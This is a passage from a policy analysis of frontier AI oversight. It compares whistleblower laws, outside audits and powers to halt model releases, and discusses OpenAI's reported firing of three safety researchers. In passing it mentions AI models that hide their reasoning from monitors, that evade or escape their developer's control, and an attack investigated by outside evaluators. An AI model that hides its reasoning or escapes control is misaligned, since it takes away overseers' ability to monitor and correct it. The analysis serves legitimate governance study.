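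The bill would protect the report about 30 deaths, and probably the one about a lawful release if the company had ignored a serious danger. It would help less with the false safety claim because a breach of SB 53 violates state law. The employee would have to show that the claim also broke a federal rule, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, or that it concealed a danger the company was neglecting. The bill was still pending in December 2026 and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it.

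In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants as well as employees, and also relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers can report to the company or directly to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

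The directive also protects people who go public in certain circumstances, such as when an authority received their report but took no appropriate action in time, or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A European employee who had warned the authorities about a dangerous model could therefore go to a newspaper if they ignored her. California's Section 1107.1 has no comparable protection.

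Whistleblower protection in Europe depends on a breach of the law, or at least on conduct that defeats the law's purpose. This requirement is less limiting than it would be in California because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing such a model without safeguards that the safety team considered essential may well violate that duty, even if the company's own framework allowed it. The AI Act also sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic.

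| | Section 1107.1 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Covered employees | Current and former employees and contractors | Almost anyone with a working relationship |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53 and catastrophic dangers | Federal violations, neglected dangers and security lapses | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Who may receive it | Attorney General, federal authorities, some colleagues | Federal agencies, Congress, some colleagues | The company, public authorities and sometimes the public |
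| Status in December 2026 | In force | Pending | In force |

Most of the best-known frontier developers are American, and European law would probably offer little help to a researcher in San Francisco. She could report to the AI Office, but the countries that enforce the directive would struggle to protect her from a Californian employer.

### Evidence from other industries

It's too early to tell whether any of these laws makes AI companies safer. The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud, lawsuits against companies, and accidents at work.

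*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It credited employees with about 17% of detections, auditors with 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, with 7%. No group accounted for more than a fifth, so employees were one important source among several.

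Their comparison between industries is more striking. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. Much health care fraud cheats government programmes, and a federal law gives people who expose it a share of the money the government recovers. Health care companies may differ in other ways, but the large gap fits the theory that rewards encourage whistleblowing. Whistleblowers also had good reason to want compensation. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly altered.

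Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. A reward would be hard to design because a danger that has not yet caused harm produces no money to share. Even a fifth of SB 53's maximum penalty would be only $200,000, a tenth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. The fraud study also covers only cases that somebody uncovered, so it can't measure how often employees noticed a problem and kept quiet.

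Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from NAVEX Global, a company that runs internal reporting systems for other businesses. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they found that companies whose employees used these systems more had fewer lawsuits and government fines. In a *Harvard Business Review* article (2018) based on more than 1.2 million reports, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years.

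This could just mean that well-run companies encourage complaints and also stay out of court. The research still helps directors interpret the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires. Many complaints may mean that employees trust the system. If a developer with several hundred safety staff receives none all year, its directors should ask whether employees are afraid to complain.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence on cause and effect. It uses changes in state unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job. Legislators do not set these benefits with any one workplace in mind, so a later change in complaints is unlikely to reflect a change in how dangerous that workplace was. When benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety agency, so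 fear of losing income had evidently kept some of them silent.

AI researchers probably care less about unemployment benefits, since they can find new jobs quickly, but they may lose shares worth far more than a year's pay. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in shares if she were fired, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of being fired if she reports a danger. Her expected loss from reporting is $400,000. A guaranteed $10,000 award after a dismissal would reduce it by $2,000. An even chance of recovering the shares in court would reduce it by $200,000. For someone in her position, the burden of proof matters much more than the fine.

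### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason, and two of the researchers link their dismissal to conversations with outside evaluators.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story, describes how security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

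Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang says she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

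The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. They wrote in an open letter that they had communicated with external parties in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In its statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with one outside group. A spokeswoman said that the use of Signal was unapproved but not the only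 reason, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

Neither account gives outsiders enough to judge. Companies often have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution for people who handle secrets, as Korbak argues, but they can also destroy the record that would show what somebody said.

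SB 53's section 1107.1 does not protect a conversation with METR, whatever the employee reveals and however serious the danger, because METR is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority and has no authority over OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's permission to have the conversation would help an employee show that he had followed company policy, but it would not make METR a protected recipient. Even if Korbak is right about why OpenAI fired him, the section may give him no claim on that ground. The federal bill and the EU directive do not list private evaluators as recipients either.

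The researchers' warnings inside the company come closer to what the statute protects. Balesni says he spoke with a board member and a senior executive about a proposal against designs that hide a model's reasoning. Both probably count as people with authority over him. It is less clear whether a warning about possible future designs describes a "specific and substantial danger", but he could argue that it does, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control.

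If a court accepted that argument and found that the warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its explanation with specific evidence. A judge could then examine facts that the public cannot see.

Trade secret law could also matter here, since the leak concerned the internal design of OpenAI's models. Section 1102.5, as given in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), has an exception for employers' actions against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, but section 1107.1 does not. If a secret design posed a catastrophic danger, a covered employee could probably describe it to the Attorney General, but she could not safely describe it to METR.

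### Why evaluators need staff who can talk

The dismissals may have frightened people who still work at OpenAI. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote in a post, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, that employees may be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees don't know what the three did wrong and can't be sure they won't do the same.

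An assessor is much less likely to learn of a problem when employees are afraid to speak. Suppose ten employees know about a problem and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. There is an 89% chance that at least one of them will. If fear lowers each person's chance to 3%, the assessor has only a 26% chance of hearing about it. If only two people know, because an executive overruled a warning in a small meeting, the same fear lowers the chance from 36% to 6%. These figures assume that people decide independently. In practice, dismissing one employee can silence a whole team, which lowers the assessor's chance further.

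OpenAI has not abandoned outside evaluation, although the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to do so. The company announced four pilots in November, one of them with METR. But an assessor from Apollo Research still has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list, and after October an employee may hesitate to start one.

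The simplest legal remedy would be to add contracted evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. OpenAI could fairly object to protecting disclosures to all outsiders, because that would make leaks to competitors hard to punish, but it has already chosen its contracted evaluators and bound them to confidentiality. The protection could be limited to subjects they were hired to assess.

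Companies could also write clearer rules without waiting for a new law. In their letter, which thezvi quotes, the three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on dealing with outside safety groups, so that nobody "has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic has been much clearer, telling its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories.

Anthropic's excluded categories include model architectures, the internal designs of its models, because the company considers them especially likely to leak. But the researchers at OpenAI were worried about a new architecture. A better rule would let an employee tell an evaluator that a planned design will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, without explaining how the design works.

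## Which remedies current policy emphasizes

Legislators, regulators and companies have adopted or proposed nearly every remedy for biased and overridden safety findings, but some of these measures will not start for another year and others may never become law. The laws of 2025 seem to have favoured disclosure, but the claim that they also favoured whistleblowers is mostly wrong. The claim that law and practice moved toward outside audits in 2026 needs heavy qualification. The power to stop a release still seems to be rare.

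### Twelve instruments compared

The table covers twelve instruments, including laws, bills, codes and promises. An instrument acts on findings if it makes somebody test a model or check the testing. It acts on decisions if it reveals, punishes or prevents what a company does with the results. It adds knowledge if it leads to evidence that would not otherwise exist. It exposes conduct if it lets people outside the company learn what the company did. It binds a developer if breaking it can bring a legal penalty.

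| Instrument | Acts on | What it does | Binds developers | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Both | Adds knowledge, exposes conduct, can stop a release | Yes | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Both | Adds knowledge, exposes conduct | No, but signing helps show compliance with the Act | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Decisions | Exposes conduct | Yes | Yes |
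| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Decisions | Exposes conduct | Yes | Mostly from January 2027 |
| Federal whistleblower bill (2025) | Decisions | Exposes conduct | It would | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Both | Adds knowledge, exposes conduct | Yes | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 (2026) | Findings | Adds knowledge | No | From January 2027 |
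| California's AB 1405 (2026) | Both | Adds knowledge | No, only auditors | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Both | Adds knowledge, exposes conduct, can stop a release | It would | No |
| Reported rewrite of the FRONTIER Act (2026) | Both | The same, if it keeps the emergency orders | It would | No |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | Both | Adds knowledge, exposes conduct, can stop a release | It would | No |
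| White House accord (2026) | Both | Adds knowledge | No | Yes, as a promise |

In December 2026, only SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were in force and binding on developers. Other parts of the Act, such as its duties for high-risk AI systems, start later.

Some of the table's classifications are debatable. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the results of its risk assessments and describe its use of outside assessors. But the law doesn't require the developer to hire any or set a standard for the testing, so the table lists it as acting only on decisions. A more generous reader could count it under both headings, because a developer that promises a test in its framework must run it.

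### Disclosure and whistleblowers in 2025

The claim about 2025 holds for disclosure. Like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended in 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using one regulatory template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York but have 15 days in California. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the New York law's start date, though WXXI News (2026) reports that developers had to register from November.

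Whistleblowers gained much less. Of the three instruments adopted in 2025, only SB 53 gave employees new legal protection. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so New York employees have to rely on the state's general law. Under the EU Code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company doesn't punish staff who go to the authorities, which is much weaker than a right to sue. Congress has not passed the federal whistleblower bill, which also dates from 2025.

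Interest in whistleblowers also continued after 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that SB 315 creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers too.

Congress has been less consistent. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covered whistleblower protections (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, and its *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower section. They may have left the subject to the bill already pending in the Senate. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, though,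 auditors would gain access to a company's staff, who would have no new federal protection for speaking frankly to them.

### The move toward outside audits

All seven instruments from 2026 involve outside auditors or evaluators. Of the earlier ones, only the EU Code commits developers to using them regularly, so the move toward outside checks began in Europe a year before it reached American law.

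Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law requires a yearly audit of developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this audit has no counterpart in California or New York law. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

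Most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but Wilson Sonsini (2026) note that the audits and the safety-framework rules take effect later. The audits start in January 2028, about 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the delay as time for developers to build compliance programmes. Auditors also need time, since few firms can competently judge a frontier developer's safety work. Still, the wait is long for an industry that releases new models every few months.

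California regulated auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating *independent verification organizations*, auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. A designated organization may charge market-rate fees to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the organization's conclusions. No developer has to hire one. The law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

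In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described an early version of the bill that would have shielded developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. This immunity would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer. Under the signed law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Legislators were right to drop the immunity, because companies would have paid well for a lenient certifier, and the Gujarat audits show the risk of letting a factory choose an inspector who will pass it. But without the immunity, a company that expects bad results has little reason to ask for an audit.

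The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version also let the public report an auditor's misconduct, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). LegiList's *AB 1405*, a digest written before the signing, mentions a ban on auditors preventing their employees from whistleblowing or punishing them for it. Such a ban would be useful because a junior auditor may be the only person who knows that a senior one softened a report to keep a client.

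The White House accord followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes each of its four parts. The companies will put controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, have an outside auditor or evaluator check them again, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. The accord is the only instrument in the table that provides for such a committee.

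None of the four commitments requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. A company could therefore keep its promise even if it hired a lenient evaluator and showed the report only to its directors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

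In December 2026, the move toward audits consisted mostly of duties that had not yet taken effect, bills and promises. No American law then in force required a frontier developer to have its safety work audited. Company practice changed faster than the law. METR's researchers were already working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced its four pilots.

### What an audit checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a step from transparency to verification. The outside auditor mainly verifies whether the company did what its own safety framework and the law require, so the audit is less of a remedy for biased findings than it sounds.

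The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes such an audit in more detail. Every year, a large developer would hire an outside auditor to report whether the company had "substantially complied" with its framework and to describe any material departures and the reasons for them. The auditor would also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework had real authority. The framework must cover the company's danger thresholds, its tests, and how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use, so a competent auditor would have to examine decisions as well as findings.

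A compliance audit is better at catching an overridden finding than a biased one. In the hypothetical bioweapons case where executives ignored the large trial, an auditor with the test report and the release records would see the breach at once. The company that ran the twenty-volunteer trial would pass the audit, because it released the model as its framework allowed. The auditor could object only if the framework, which the company itself writes, had promised a larger trial.

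A yearly audit can also come too late. A company that overrides a warning the week after one audit could sell the model for most of a year before the next one. The audit might still deter executives who expect someone to discover the override eventually, but it can't help anyone harmed in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act would add a second kind of review for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would retain a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge at least once every six months whether the developer's safety framework and practices are adequate. The organization could criticize the small trial even if the developer had followed its framework exactly.

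Several details of the bill respond to problems that evaluators have already had:

- The organization would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so executives could not quietly bury it.
- The report would have to describe any important limit on what the evaluators were allowed to see. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research could not even mention OpenAI's redactions.
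- A new Commerce official could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as engineers re-measured the factories in Gujarat.
- An organization could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

The order to reproduce findings is the closest any of the American instruments comes to replication. An official must choose to use it, whereas the back-checks in Gujarat were routine. The developer would also still choose and pay its verifier. The verifier has a reason to be strict because it could lose its licence, but a lenient verifier keeps its client this year and loses its licence only if something goes wrong later.

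The bill's standard of adequacy may be more permissive than it sounds. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a company expects its model to produce $20 billion in benefits and carry a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion, so the safeguards are adequate. Many people would refuse that gamble, particularly if the benefits went to customers and the losses to everybody else. The company also knows the most about the benefits and has a strong interest in a high estimate.

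### Who can stop a release

The European Commission has the strongest power in force to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer correct a breach, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

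This combination suits both kinds of failure. If the Commission suspects that a reassuring test was too weak, it can arrange a better one, and if that test shows a danger, it can act on the result. But its power covers only the European market. It can't withdraw a model from American customers, and it would struggle to stop a company in San Francisco from using a dangerous model internally. Developers also don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so officials may learn of a problem only when people are already using the model. The enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how readily the Commission will use them.

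In the United States, no federal official has a comparable power designed for AI models. A June 2026 executive order provided for federal agencies to review new frontier models, but Mollenkamp describes those reviews as voluntary. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban.

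The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verification organization that found such a risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, so the burden of proof would fall on the side that wanted to stop, as it did the night before the Challenger launch.

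The power's usefulness would depend on how "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, even if the catastrophe is years away. On that reading, a model that already gives real help with biological weapons would qualify as soon as the public could use it. A developer's lawyers would argue that "imminent" must mean the disaster itself is close, and a judge might agree. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the definition.

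Anthropic's draft bill would set a higher bar for halting a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for the halt. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The firm notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale, but the test concerns future risk, so a model could meet it before hurting anyone.

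A judge would protect companies from a hasty or vindictive official, but going to court takes time. If a launch is three weeks away, the department has to reach its own conclusion and then convince a court before the model ships, using technical evidence that the company mostly controls.

Both bills also depend heavily on the Commerce Department's willingness to act. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's order the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on these grounds, and Anthropic's draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending one. The president can dismiss the secretary at will, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes Trump calling the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". A secretary who shared that view could leave the power unused for years, whatever the evaluators reported.

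Other proposals would divide the authority differently. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes Senate talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models. The negotiators also discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block a release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down and would give a role to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Its sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, says in his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

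Few laws therefore include a power to stop a release, and the many proposals that would add one are unlikely to become law. The present Congress ends in early January, when all its pending bills lapse. Democrats won both houses in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. To override a veto, a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

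The same roundup relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The reported changes do not include the emergency orders, so she may have left them unchanged.

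### What counting provisions leaves out

The main objection to this table is that it gives every instrument one row, however strong or weak, so California's voluntary scheme for verifiers takes up as much space as the AI Act. The codes also hide differences between laws of the same type. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both expose conduct, but California officials decided that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

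Adding a law to the table can even leave less law in force. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state laws targeted. If the bill passed, the table would gain one federal law and might lose much of those three. The exchange could still be worthwhile, since the federal bill is stronger on most points, but counting laws can't show that. Under the reported rewrite, federal law would override only state laws that are less strict.

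One way to adjust for strength is to compare the penalties with what a violation is worth. In the earlier invented example, launching two months early gains a company $40 million, far more than the maximum fine for a violation under SB 53 or the $3 million that a repeat offender in Illinois might pay. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million per violation per day would come to about $60 million over two months, so delaying the launch would be cheaper. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, which would equal the gain in four days.

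A maximum penalty matters only if somebody is likely to impose it. With a 10% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty falls from $60 million to $6 million, and the company launches early after all. California's spending plans are not encouraging, since the state estimated in 2025 that running the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, more than its Department of Justice requested for enforcing SB 53 and other new mandates.

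The table also omits older laws not written for AI. These laws already give courts some power to restrain a developer, though usually after the damage has occurred. California's suit against OpenAI is based on such laws, and none of the new American statutes has yet produced anything as consequential.

When strength and enforcement are taken into account, disclosure looks more dominant in the United States than it does in the table, because SB 53 is the only American statute listed that was fully in force in December 2026. The power to stop a release still looks rare, although the one clear example is backed by the largest fines in force in the table. The shift toward audits looks weaker, because Illinois's auditors won't begin until 2028 and will mainly check whether companies kept promises they wrote themselves.

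Until then, the unenforceable accord may affect American developers' behaviour more than the Illinois statute does. OpenAI has already tied its four pilots to the accord, and journalists, investors and prosecutors can hold the signatories to their public commitment. California is already using public assurances against OpenAI, and the next prosecutor could use a signed promise of independent audits in the same way.
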